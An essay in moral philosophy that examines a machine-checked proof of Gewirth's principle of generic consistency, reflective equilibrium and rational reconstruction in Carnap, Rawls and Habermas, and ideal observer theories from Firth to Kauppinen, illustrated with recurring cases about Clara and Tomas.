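"PPA" stands for "prospective purposive agent", which they define as anyone who acts on some purpose, and "FWB" stands for having freedom and well-being. The theorem therefore states that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Having a right to something means that nobody ought to interfere with one's having it:

RightTo a φ = Oᵢ(∀b. ¬InterferesWith b (φ a))

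Oᵢ is an obligation operator without an explicit condition. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second.

They also had to check that their axioms were consistent, because contradictory axioms would entail every conclusion. They used Nitpick, a program that looks for a model, which is a small imaginary situation in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick found one with one context, one individual and two possible worlds. It needs two worlds because the axioms require that every individual could have freedom and well-being and could also lack them. The model proves that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are plausible. It also includes no disagreement between individuals, since it has only one.

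### The premises Gewirth left out

The argument was not valid as Gewirth had stated it, so Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added several premises. One is that anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in every context. Another is that someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is no longer possible in any of the situations still open. This premise makes it easy to get from "it ought to be possible for Clara to have freedom and well-being" to "nobody ought to interfere with her having them". But it also implies that if an avalanche buries a lone climber, leaving him unable to do anything, some individual has interfered with him.

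They also amended Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". Their logic already contains a version of it, because nothing impossible can be obligatory. For the proof they needed the stronger principle that "ought" implies "*ought to* can":

Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ

If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible. This principle is close to Gewirth's remark that if I ought to do something, I ought to be free to do it. The principle is less obvious when people have opposing duties. A sentry may have a duty to hold a fort, but the soldiers attacking it will not agree that they ought to leave him free to do so.

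The most important addition links what is good for an agent to what ought to be the case:

◇ₚφ → O⟨φ | □ᴰ Good a φ⟩

In words, if a state of affairs φ is possible, then φ ought to be the case, given that φ is a priori good for agent a. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller explain in the comments to the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, that this premise represents the idea of "seeking the good" and is the weakest they could find that makes the argument valid.

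The axiom is in fact much stronger than it looks. In *Theory CJDDLplus*, the file that defines the logic, one theorem is that φ can be obligatory given σ only if φ and σ are both true in some world. A conditional obligation therefore requires its condition to be true somewhere. Consider what this implies about Tomas *lacking* freedom and well-being, which the axioms treat as possible:

1. By the axiom, Tomas ought to lack freedom and well-being, given that lacking them is a priori good for him.
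2. That condition must be true in some world. But a statement that begins with □ᴰ is true either in every world or in none, so lacking freedom and well-being really is a priori good for Tomas.
3. He could have freedom and well-being or lack them, and in such cases another theorem of the logic allows us to drop the condition. So Tomas ought to lack freedom and well-being.

The same reasoning shows that he ought to have them. The logic allows conflicting obligations, so this does not produce a contradiction, and Nitpick can still find a model. But the axiom makes everything that may or may not happen both obligatory and forbidden, which Gewirth cannot have intended.

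The Isabelle proof depends on this unintended strength. It uses the axiom, not Clara's purpose, to show that something is good for her. The derivation of her right does not use Gewirth's first premise, that she acts for a purpose, and the same steps would give the right to an individual who had never acted.

The fault is easy to repair by replacing the axiom with an ordinary conditional: if φ is a priori good for some agent, and φ could either be the case or not, then φ ought to be the case. The proof then depends on Clara's purpose. Since she is an agent in every context, she always has some purpose that she regards as good and for which she needs freedom and well-being. Freedom and well-being are therefore a priori good for her, so she ought to have them, and the rest of the proof works as before.

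### Whose "ought" is it?

An egoist would still reject the repaired axiom. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's obligation operators apply to states of affairs and don't specify an agent, so Oᵢ(FWB Clara) means that it ought to be the case, from anyone's point of view, that Clara has freedom and well-being. They describe the obligation as instrumental, which suggests that it depends on the agent's own purposes, as when Clara ought to look after her health if she wants to get anything done. But the formula doesn't mean that Clara ought to protect her freedom and well-being for the sake of her purposes.

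Suppose Tomas is an egoist. He agrees that Clara's survival is good for Clara and that she has every reason to swim for the plank. He denies that her survival therefore ought to be the case in a sense that gives him a duty. To express his view we can write O[x]φ for "φ ought to be the case relative to x's purposes". He would accept an axiom that takes us from "φ is a priori good for x" to O[x]φ. If we change the other axioms to match, the proof gives this result for every agent x:

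O[x](nobody interferes with x's freedom and well-being)

Gewirth's principle requires the following for every agent x and every other agent y:

O[y](nobody interferes with x's freedom and well-being)

Tomas ought to leave Clara the plank relative to her purposes, but it does not follow that he ought to do so relative to his own. None of the axioms connects these two claims. Critics had already found this gap in Gewirth's informal argument. The formal version seems to close it only because its "ought" operator does not specify an agent and so cannot distinguish the two claims.

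A Gewirthian might reasonably answer that a moral "ought" is not relative to anyone's purposes, so an operator without an agent is the right one for the conclusion. But the axiom then takes us from what one agent values to what ought to be the case for everybody, and Gewirth was supposed to prove that this step is valid.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they chose Gewirth's theory to demonstrate a method, not to defend the theory. They describe the problems they fixed in it as minor, but the missing premise about goodness seems to be a major one, since it contains the step that critics had disputed for forty years. Isabelle established that the theorem follows from the axioms. It cannot check whether a rational agent has to accept those axioms, or whether "ought" means the same in the formal proof as in *Reason and Morality*.

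Kai Nielsen, whom Kornai quotes, thought that Gewirth's thesis "just has to be wrong" and that all that remained was to find out where. The formal proof makes that much easier, because anyone who denies the conclusion must reject the underlying logic, a definition or one of nine axioms. An amoralist can reject the axiom about goodness, in its original or repaired form. The amoralist can accept the other eight without contradiction, because they can all be true in a world where nobody has any obligations.

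## Rational reconstruction: putting existing moral judgements in logical order

Gewirth wanted a proof that would bind even an amoralist. Rational reconstruction is more modest, because it begins with moral judgements that people already make and looks for a consistent set of principles that would produce them. Clara and Tomas disagree about the bridge, but they agree that people should normally keep their promises and that anyone who can easily save a drowning child should do so. If they could find the principles behind the judgements they share, they might also be able to use those principles to decide what to do about the heavy man.

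### Carnap's replacements for vague concepts

The method comes from the philosophy of science. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, observed that real thinking is vague and often skips steps that a complete argument would need. He left the study of real thinking to psychologists and said the theory of knowledge should construct a logical substitute, which starts and ends where the thinker did but gets there by steps that anyone can justify. A mathematician does something similar when she publishes a proof that may look nothing like the way she found it. So a reconstruction isn't flawed just because nobody actually reasons like that.

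Reichenbach took the term from Rudolf Carnap, who had used it in 1928. Carnap later preferred the word "explication" for the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, uses Carnap's example of fish. The everyday concept suits a fishmonger, but biologists replaced it with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. Carnap had four tests for a good replacement, each a matter of degree:

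- Similarity: people can use the new concept in place of the old one where it matters, although some cases may change sides, as whales did.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are clearer.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept helps people to state many general laws.
- Simplicity: if several candidates do well on the other tests, the simplest is best.

Brun also finds explications in ethics. For example, T. M. Scanlon proposes that blaming someone means judging that their actions show attitudes that damage their relations with others, and seeing one's own relationship with them as changed. On this account, a woman who thinks her brother's lie was wrong but sees no change in their relationship does not blame him. Some people would say that she does, but Scanlon could treat her case as Carnap treated the whale.

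The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, reports Peter Strawson's objection that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague. His answer does not help much with the bridge dispute, because replacing "permissible" with "saves the most lives" would not settle it any more than Locke's definitions would. Carnap also thought reconstructions could only be more or less useful for some purpose, with no single correct one, and Clara and Tomas have different purposes.

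### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls asked whether any reasonable procedure could decide between people's competing interests. He compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports conclusions. Logicians look at how people weigh evidence when they do it well and try to state the rules. Rawls wanted to do the same with the decisions of people he called competent moral judges.

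These judges are much less capable than ideal reasoners. They need normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, and knowledge of the facts of the case. They must also be open to argument, aware of their own biases, and able to imagine what other people's interests mean to them. Rawls did not require them to hold any particular principles. He wanted to count a principle as better supported if competent judges' decisions fit it, which would be circular if judges had to apply that principle to qualify as competent.

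Only some of a competent judge's decisions count as considered judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard all sides, and must feel certain of the decision. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and competent judges must generally decide similar cases the same way. The judge must also not have reached the decision by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a decision derived from a principle cannot be a fair test of it.

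Clara's and Tomas's verdicts about the push fail at least three of these conditions. Their case is imaginary, competent people disagree about it, and both argued from a principle. Under Rawls's procedure, we therefore set these verdicts aside and look for principles that would account for their judgements about easier cases.

A set of principles accounts for the judgements if any competent person who applied it to the same cases would reach the same decisions. It need not describe how the judges actually thought. Rawls did not think this was enough to justify the principles, so he added three tests. Competent judges should tend to accept the principles after open discussion, and the principles should resolve cases that had puzzled people and sometimes convince people that a considered judgement was mistaken. For example, people often blame others for traits they would have had even if they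 had chosen otherwise. When someone points out a rule against such blame, many accept it and withdraw the blame.

Rawls tested some of his principles on the Inquisition, which defended persecuting heretics by saying that heresy led other people to damnation. One principle forbids denying a person's claim for the sake of someone else's without good inductive evidence that the two seriously conflict. The inquisitors had no such evidence, so the persecution was unjust. An inquisitor could reply that scripture is better evidence, but Rawls's competent judges must be willing to use inductive logic to decide what to believe, so he would probably not qualify. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that Rawls's results are more doctrinaire than his method should allow. Excluding the inquisitor seems fair, but it means that competent judges agree partly because of how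 Rawls chose them.

### Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which principles and judgements fit together. Nelson Goodman had already described a similar process in logic, where people reject a rule if it permits an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not give up.

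In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight distinguishes narrow from wide equilibrium. In a narrow one, people find principles that match their initial judgements and smooth out a few irregularities. A snob who did this would hold more consistent but still snobbish views. To reach a wide equilibrium, people must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. They may revise any judgement, and Rawls described even the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust as a provisional fixed point. Nobody could examine every principle and argument, so people can only approach a perfectly wide equilibrium.

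In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) works through a small example. Suppose Tomas believes that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages, that a bystander may divert a tram so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five. He considers the principle that people must let five die if saving them requires killing one. This principle supports his views about the judge and the bridge but contradicts his view about diverting the tram. He can change his mind about the diversion or look for another principle.

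To compare such options, Freivogel uses a formal model from Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. It gives each combination of judgements and principles a score:

Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F

A measures how well the principles account for the person's current judgements, S measures how much the principles cover relative to how many there are, and F measures how close the current judgements are to the original ones. With these weights, Tomas accepts the principle and condemns the diversion. Staying close to his original judgements counts for a tenth of the score, so giving one up lowers the score only slightly.

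Freivogel chose the weights because they help the model reach a full equilibrium, but this does not show that a rational person must use them. Someone who cared more about the original judgements might keep the one about the diversion and reject the principle. Freivogel's simulations increased agreement, but they did not always lead to a single result, even with the weights fixed.

### Two systems and a diver

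Two people can also reach different principles without giving up any judgements. Suppose Clara and Tomas agree about the first three cases in the table below. Clara explains them by saying that people should break a promise if doing so prevents a much greater loss than it causes, and should otherwise keep it. Tomas says that people should break a promise only if the person they made it to would have accepted that exception at the time. Both add that someone who has made no promise should save as many people as possible, provided this does not involve killing anyone.

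The fourth case is new. A diver has agreed to repair a harbour wall only because a boat pilot promised to stay above him, whatever else happened, and pull him up. While he is under water, five people fall into the sea a mile away. No other boat can reach them in time, and the diver will drown if the pilot leaves.

| Case | Clara's principle | Tomas's principle |
|---|---|---|
| A man on his way to meet a friend for lunch sees a child drowning. | Save the child, because a life matters far more than a lunch. | Save the child, because the friend would have accepted this exception. |
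| A woman has promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, and a stranger wants a lift to save a bus fare. | Drive the neighbour, because the stranger has little to lose. | Drive the neighbour, who would not have accepted this exception. |
| A pilot who has promised nothing can reach either five swimmers or one. | Save the five. | Save the five. |
| The pilot who promised to stay with the diver hears about the five people in the sea. | Leave, because five deaths are a much greater loss than one. | Stay, because the diver would not have accepted this exception. |

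Clara and Tomas can't settle this by consulting their judgements about the diver, since those differ too. More cases like the lunch and the airport won't help if both principles fit them. The same problem arises for any list of judgements, because it covers a limited number of cases and different principles can fit them all, as different curves can pass through the same points. Carnap's preference for simplicity doesn't help much either. Clara has to compare losses of different kinds, while Tomas has to work out what someone would have accepted, and neither task is obviously simpler.

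To reach a wide equilibrium, they might ask why promises matter. If promises matter mainly because they let people rely on one another when taking risks, the pilot should probably stay, but if they matter because people suffer when others break them, she should probably go. Tomas cannot, however, support his principle with a theory of promising if his only evidence for the theory is that it gives the right answers about the lunch and the airport. Knight attributes this point to Norman Daniels, who required background theories to draw on judgements other than those that already support the principles.

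Tomas could look for independent evidence in how divers work. Perhaps few of them would dive if pilots left whenever they could do more good elsewhere. Clara could accept this and count the lost repairs among the harms of breaking a promise. If those harms were large enough, she would agree that the pilot should stay. But she and Tomas would still disagree if nobody would ever hear about this broken promise.

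### Coherent conclusions from terrible judgements

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more basic problem in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). They imagined someone whose considered judgements include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. This person follows the method without a mistake, and the claim survives. Kelly and McGrath did not think this makes the claim reasonable to believe. A defender of the method could allow only starting judgements that a person has good reason to hold. But then most of the justification would come from whatever makes those judgements reasonable, and the method does not explain what that is.

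Rawls's early procedure excludes the killer's claim because other competent judges do not agree with it. This works only if the killer is unusual. In a society where everyone calmly accepted random killing, the judgement that it is acceptable would be as stable as our judgements about promises.

The method also requires people who are not too frightened to think, and random killing would leave few of them. Anyone who thinks people ought to use the method therefore has a reason to oppose random killing. But that reason hardly applies to a rule that required one secret murder every fifty years, because such a rule would frighten almost nobody.

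According to Knight, most supporters of reflective equilibrium refuse to exclude unjustified judgements at the start, because they think people should work out which ones are justified during the process. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also argues against selecting judgements in advance. Rawls allowed people to discard judgements in which they have little confidence, but Knight shows how this can backfire. Suppose a man on the far right feels some hesitant sympathy for equality. If he discards it for being hesitant, he loses one of the few things that might have changed his mind. This is a good reason to include hesitant judgements, but it does not help with a killer who has no such doubts.

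These replies make it likely that many people with bad starting judgements would improve them, but Kelly and McGrath still seem right that coherence is not enough. Defenders can fairly ask what anyone could use besides coherence. People who reject the killer's claim do so because it conflicts with their own moral judgements, which they have not justified independently either. Desires raise a similar difficulty, since Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, thinks reason puts pressure on some of them to be general and coherent too.

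### What anyone who argues must presuppose

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas looked for starting points that a person cannot reject while arguing about them. He too called his method reconstruction, but he wanted to reconstruct a skill instead of a set of opinions. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and Habermas thought they know how to argue in much the same way. His reconstruction tries to state the rules they follow when arguing, so it can be wrong, as a grammar book can, whereas Carnap thought no version of a reconstruction was the correct one.

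In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, Habermas listed some of the rules. Everyone who can speak may take part. They may question any claim, make claims of their own, and express their wishes and needs, and nobody may use force to stop them. Suppose a landlord says, "We kept the tenants out of the meeting and established that the new rule is fair to everyone." He presents the rule as supported by reasons, but he has prevented the people most likely to object from giving theirs. Habermas called this a performative contradiction, because the landlord's action conflicts with what he must presuppose to make his claim.

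Habermas thought he could derive a principle of universalisation from these rules and an idea of what it means to justify a norm, but he only sketched the derivation. Under this principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would probably have for each person's interests. The rules of argument require the landlord to let his tenants speak, but he could listen, lose the argument and still raise the rent. Habermas agreed that rules for discussion do not automatically apply to what people do afterwards, so he offered universalisation as a test for norms, not as a direct command to the landlord. It is still unclear why a landlord who only wants the rent should care whether his rule passes the test.

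Habermas also insisted that people cannot complete this test alone. However well Clara and Tomas reason, they would have to discuss the bridge case with the heavy man and the five people on the track. The five might accept a norm that permits pushing, while the man might accept only one that forbids it. If they could not all freely agree to either norm, neither would be valid, and the bystander would still have to decide whether to push.

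### Correcting moral opinion or starting from it

Natural lawyers claim to know principles that can correct moral opinion, while Rawls's method takes moral opinion as its data. If everyone in a village thought it acceptable to rob travellers, like the Germans Aquinas mentions, a narrow reconstruction of the villagers' judgements would produce a principle that protects only their neighbours' property.

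A critic using wide reflective equilibrium could ask the villagers whether it is wrong for others to rob them when they travel. If they say it is, the critic can ask what makes their own victims different. But they might instead reply that every village may rob outsiders, and that they have no complaint when it happens to them. If they have considered the alternatives and their other judgements fit with this view, the critic has no conflict left to point out.

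A natural law theorist would say that the robbers damage goods such as health and harmony with other people, which are as good for travellers as for villagers. Finnis and his colleagues do not claim to prove that these things are good, so they can only point out that the villagers look after their own health and value their own friendships, and hope the villagers will see why these matter in a stranger's life too. So the natural law theorist also has to appeal to something the villagers already accept.

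If the villagers are still not persuaded, the natural lawyer will say that they have failed to grasp a truth about human good. The critic can also say that robbery is wrong, since that judgement is part of the critic's own equilibrium. But the critic cannot claim that the villagers would have discovered this by using the method properly. The natural lawyer's claim is stronger, but it gives the villagers no further reason to believe it.

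## Ideal observers: right is what a fully informed, impartial judge would approve

The villagers who rob travellers profit from it, and most have probably never imagined losing everything on a road far from home. Ideal observer theorists think that such bias and ignorance make moral judgements unreliable. They imagine a fully informed, impartial judge, and hold that an act is right if this judge would approve of it and wrong if the judge would disapprove. On their theory, the villagers can be mistaken even if all their judgements are consistent with one another.

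In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, Harman (1986) finds the idea in the eighteenth-century philosophers Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith, and compares it with a familiar view of colour. A red ball may look orange in yellow light, but it is still red because it would look red to a normal person in good light. On the ideal observer view, an act that a prejudiced crowd hates is likewise still right if impartial people who knew all the facts would favour it.

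### Firth's definition

Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1952, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*. On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way", where x is the act and the reaction is a kind of approval. No such observer has to exist, just as a ball in a dark cupboard can be red without anyone looking at it. Firth gave the observer six characteristics:

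- It is omniscient about non-moral facts. Firth saw no weaker requirement that would guarantee that the observer missed nothing relevant.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can imagine every event, and everyone's experience of it, as vividly as if it were perceiving them all at once.
- It is disinterested, so it has no desires that favour particular people as such.
- It is dispassionate, so it has no emotions such as jealousy or personal hatred, which are directed at particular people as such.
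- It is consistent, so it reacts to the same act in the same way whenever it considers it.
- In all other respects it is a normal human being.

A disinterested observer still has desires, or it would not react to anything. Suppose Clara wants the heavy man to live because he is her uncle, and would care less if she found out he was not. Firth called properties like "being Clara's uncle" essentially particular because nobody can define them without using a name or a word like "my", as Jaśtal (2007) explains in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*. An ideal observer can care that the man has a niece who loves him, but not that the niece is Clara. Jonathan Harrison asked why the observer should react alike to two acts that differ only in which individuals they involve. Most people would agree that it should, but that is a moral opinion, and on Firth's theory the observer's reactions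 determine which moral opinions are true.

Firth left out moral knowledge because including it would make the definition circular. Suppose the observer disapproved of the push because it knew that pushing was wrong. If "wrong" just means "disapproved of by the observer", then the observer would disapprove of the push because it disapproves of the push, an explanation Harman calls perverse. The observer has to react to other features of the act, such as the man's terror or the five lives saved.

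Eighteenth-century versions of the theory differed on which features these are. Hutcheson's spectator is benevolent and favours whatever makes people happiest. Adam Smith's spectator imagines itself in another person's situation and approves of that person's reaction if it would react the same way. It can know exactly how upset a man is about a scratched knee and still not sympathise, because it would have taken the scratch more calmly. Harman concludes that Hutcheson's theory leads to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, and that Smith's does not. Since both spectators are informed and impartial, their different verdicts must come from something else in their psychology.

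### What Brandt liked about the theory

Clara would rather take advice about the bridge from a stranger who knows the tram's speed than from the brother of someone on the track. If she found out that her verdict depended on disliking the heavy man, she would withdraw it. Richard Brandt thought that Firth's theory explained both reactions well. Kawall (2006) quotes Brandt's list of seven merits of the theory in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, and the two reactions together make up one item on it.

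Brandt also thought the theory could explain why sympathy matters in moral reflection even though moral opinions can be correct or incorrect. It allows lies, murders and broken promises to have little in common except that an ideal observer would disapprove of them. It also allows people to agree about what an act involves but disagree about whether it is right, because they can disagree about how the observer would react. Finally, it allows a person to judge an act right while disliking it, which is hard to explain if moral judgements express the speaker's own feelings, as the emotive theory holds.

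Firth's definition contains no words like "I" or "we", so when Clara says "the push is right" and Tomas says "the push is wrong", they are talking about the same imagined observers and contradict each other. If they meant "I approve of the push" and "I disapprove of it", both could be telling the truth. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on the ground that it makes such disagreements genuine. Clara and Tomas contradict each other even if the observers would not all react alike, but in that case both may be wrong.

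### Hare's archangel

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1981) described a similar figure, the archangel, who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses. Hare held that a moral judgement is a prescription, something like an instruction, and that it must be universal. Anyone who thinks an act ought to be done must prescribe it for every exactly similar case, including those in which they would be on the receiving end. Hare thought an archangel who followed these rules with full information would become a utilitarian, but he did not define rightness as what an archangel would approve.

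One of his examples concerns a driver who wants to park where someone has left a bicycle. If Clara is the driver and Tomas the cyclist, the argument goes like this:

1. If Clara judges that she ought to move the bicycle, she must also prescribe that the driver move it in a case where she is the cyclist.
2. As an archangel, she knows exactly how much Tomas minds. Hare held that she cannot fully know this without coming to want, just as strongly, that nobody move the bicycle if she were in his position.
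3. She now has one preference about what should happen if she is the driver and another about what should happen if she is the cyclist. She can prescribe only one thing for both cases, so she follows the stronger preference.
4. If Tomas were an archangel too, he would start with the cyclist's preference and acquire the driver's. He would be weighing the same two preferences, so he would reach the same verdict.

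When more people are involved, an archangel adds up all their preferences. If the six people in the tram case want equally strongly to live, an archangel will prescribe the push. Hare thought ordinary people are too ignorant and biased to reason like this in an emergency, so they should usually follow simple principles that an archangel would choose for them, such as not killing. An archangel could therefore approve of Tomas's upbringing and still disagree with his verdict.

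Tomas can reply that his objection to the push is already universal, because he would object even if he were one of the five on the track. Hare would treat this conviction as one more preference, and five people's wish to go on living would almost certainly outweigh it. But Tomas's conviction is about what people may do to satisfy preferences, so he has no reason to weigh it against them. Hare gets a single answer by weighing every preference by its strength alone, and it is not clear that the rules about prescribing universally require this. Hare also accepted that someone could avoid the argument by making no moral judgements.

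In a posthumous essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare described a dream in which he stood on a mountain, pleased to have found a rational way to answer moral questions. Then the mist lifted, and he saw around him the graves of other philosophers who had thought the same.

### Could two ideal observers disagree?

Firth did not derive his observer's verdicts from logic, so he needed some other reason to expect all ideal observers to react alike. Brandt doubted that they would. He had studied the ethics of the Hopi people of Arizona and found that many did not object when children played so roughly with captured birds that the birds soon died. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that people from different cultures might react differently even if all were fully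 informed and impartial.

Firth replied that no psychologist or anthropologist could show this. Actual people always lack some knowledge, have interests of their own and fail to imagine other people's experiences fully, which might explain all their disagreements. He thought observers who shared the traits he had listed would also share any others that affected their moral reactions. Jaśtal thinks neither side could win this argument, because people can guess at an ideal observer's reactions only by extending their own. That seems right, but it is worse for Firth, because he needs ideal observers to agree, while Brandt needs only the possibility that they don't.

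Suppose Clara and Tomas became ideal observers and considered an old man who, forty years ago, beat a shopkeeper to death for the money in the till. The old man is now dying, is sorry for what he did, and will never hurt anyone again. A judge can send him to prison for his last six months or let him spend them at home with his daughter. The shopkeeper had no family. Nobody else will ever hear about the sentence, so it cannot deter anyone.

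Clara and Tomas know all of this. They imagine the old man's nights in a cell, his daughter's grief and the shopkeeper's last minutes as vividly as if they were there. They have no connection with any of these people and would react the same way to others with the same histories. Their reactions never change. But Clara is moved more by what the old man would suffer and approves of sending him home, while Tomas is moved more by what he did and disapproves. Normal people differ in this way, so both still seem to meet Firth's definition.

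Firth could insist that one of them must have missed something. But like Aquinas's claim that passion or habit explains moral disagreement, this is hard to test without an independent sign of a mistake. If the case is possible, Firth's definition has the odd result that sending the old man home is neither right, because Tomas would not approve, nor wrong, because Clara would not disapprove. If Clara called it right and Tomas called it wrong, both would be mistaken, even though both are ideal observers.

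Some theorists would prefer to say that there is no moral truth in such cases. Thomas Carson proposed such a view in *The Status of Morality* (1984). As Ben-Moshe reports, Carson thought that if ideal observers would agree about only some issues, the theory supports a position between objectivism and relativism. They might all condemn torturing someone for fun, for example, but disagree about the old man. The more often they would disagree, the less moral truth this view leaves. If differences as ordinary as the one between Clara and Tomas are enough to divide them, there might be very little moral truth about punishment, war or abortion.

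A relativist would say that sending the old man home is right relative to observers like Clara and wrong relative to observers like Tomas. Brandt suggested that people in practice ask how they themselves would react if they were ideal observers. On this view, Clara's and Tomas's claims can both be true, but we lose Firth's explanation of why they contradict each other.

Charles Taliaferro argued against making the theory relative in *Relativising the Ideal Observer Theory* (1988), and Carson replied in *Could Ideal Observers Disagree?* (1989). Whether ideal observers could disagree depends largely on what it would be like to be omnipercipient. If someone who felt everyone's experience from the inside could have no temperament of their own, Clara and Tomas would have to react alike. But the shopkeeper would presumably have wanted his killer to go to prison, and the old man wants to go home,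 so an observer who fully shares both wishes still has to decide between them.

Another option is to add traits to the definition, such as mercy. Jaśtal points out that such additions might never end. An observer who dreads pain more than death may approve of a mercy killing that horrifies one who dreads death more, so the definition would have to specify the right amount of each fear, as well as of traits like appetite for risk and love of peace. Nobody has a complete theory of which traits affect moral reactions, and deciding how much mercy is right takes the kind of moral judgement that the observer was supposed to provide.

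### Could one mind take in every life?

Omniscience may also conflict with being otherwise normal. Brandt pointed out that an observer who knew everything could never be surprised or disappointed, so its emotions might be very unlike ours. He proposed that the observer should know only the facts that would change its reaction if it learned them. Firth answered that working out which facts these are would take another omniscient observer.

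Between 1988 and 1995, David Velleman, David Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb each raised a related problem for theories on which a person's good is whatever that person would want if fully informed. Being fully informed in this sense requires knowing what every available life would be like. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls his example of someone who wants to compare all the first kisses she might have. After the first few, she can no longer find out what the next would be like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

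The same difficulty affects omnipercipience. Not knowing what lies outside is part of what life is like for a nun who has never left her convent, so an observer who vividly remembers being a sailor cannot experience her life as she does. Even if the observer forgot each life before imagining the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it would then look back on the convent as someone who had also been a sailor. The convent might seem duller or more peaceful than it did to the nun. Velleman added that people respond differently to the same facts depending on how they picture them, so there may be no single correct way to present a life vividly.

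A defender of Firth can say that judging one act does not require comparing every possible life. This is plausible for stealing a watch but less so for the bridge case, where the observer has to appreciate what the rest of six people's lives would be like. A less idealized observer could use a rough idea of each life, but its verdict might then depend on how rough that idea was.

### Why improve the judge at all?

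Enoch raises a different objection by comparing the judge to a watch. People keep a watch charged so that it tracks the real time, which does not depend on the watch. But if the judge's reactions *determine* what is right, it is hard to see why the judge has to be informed and impartial.

Enoch considers several answers. One is that idealized reactions match our firm moral opinions better than actual ones do. But many different theories could fit those opinions, so Enoch thinks a theory needs some further reason in its favour. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that people trust their responses more when they have fully imagined what they are responding to. Enoch's explanation is that they already believe, perhaps without realising it, in values that exist independently of their responses, and think vivid imagination helps to detect them. He concedes that theorists who openly want to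 revise ordinary moral thinking can answer him more easily.

Sobel replies that information can improve a response even if there is no independent value to detect. Someone finding out which flavour of ice cream she likes best should rinse her mouth between samples, so that toothpaste or the last flavour does not affect the next. This gives her a more accurate idea of how each one tastes, which helps even if there is no independent fact about which flavour is best. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart may be picturing a marriage quite unlike the one she would have. Sobel thinks that, in a sense, she wants only the marriage she imagines, not the actual one. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

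Sobel was defending a theory of what is good for a person, and Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, doubts that Sobel's answer extends to morality. It explains why a judge should be informed but not why the judge should be impartial. A father may know exactly what a school place would mean to his daughter and to another child, and still care only about his daughter when deciding whether to cheat the other child out of it.

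The comparison with colour also weakens Enoch's explanation of why people trust informed responses. People who think that an object's colour depends on how it looks still ignore how it looks in yellow light, because they think some appearances are misleading. In ordinary moral talk, people might likewise assume only that they can make moral mistakes, not that moral facts are independent of everyone's reactions. But a defender of ideal observers still has to explain why impartial reactions are like appearances in good light.

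Kauppinen tries to explain this by asking what moral judgement is for. People who act on their immediate feelings get into trouble they want to avoid. If everyone judges by self-interest and sympathy for friends, they quarrel constantly. So they learn to give more weight to the reactions of someone who is informed, impartial and sympathetic, because people with competing goals can get along if they all take that point of view. Other problems call for other judges, such as a good critic for works of art, or an ideal advisor, as in Michael Smith's theory, for a person's own choices.

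This seems the best of the replies for a moral theory, because it explains impartiality without assuming there is a truth for the judge to detect. Tomas may still object that punishing the old man matters even though it will not prevent any conflict. And if the aim is for people to get along, a society where everyone favours mercy might do as well as one where everyone favours desert. Kauppinen's account gives people a reason to agree on one or the other, but it does not obviously favour either.

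### How could anyone know the verdict?

Linda Zagzebski objected that it is very hard to imagine how an omniscient being would respond to anything, and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord described a similar worry in discussing Hume. Kawall answers that people can predict a creature's reactions without sharing its point of view. For example, nobody needs echolocation to learn how bats behave.

Firth was explaining what makes moral judgements true, and people can use any method that helps them reach true ones. They don't have to imagine being omniscient whenever they make a decision. Marilyn Friedman recommended talking to other people instead of appealing to an ideal observer, because others may notice prejudices that a person cannot see in himself. Kawall thinks such conversations are a good way to find out what an ideal observer would approve. If Clara is hostile to old people without realising it, a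 friend who points this out will make her better at predicting what the observer would approve.

Kawall thinks that well-informed people of good character will usually predict the observer's reactions reliably. They can expect it to react badly to torture, for instance, for the same reason that they do. Someone could object that an omniscient being might react to things nobody could anticipate, so that its attitude to a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall replies that there is no reason to think so, and that knowledge does not require certainty. Nor does it require people to know that they know, because they would then also have to know that they knew that they knew, and so on without end.

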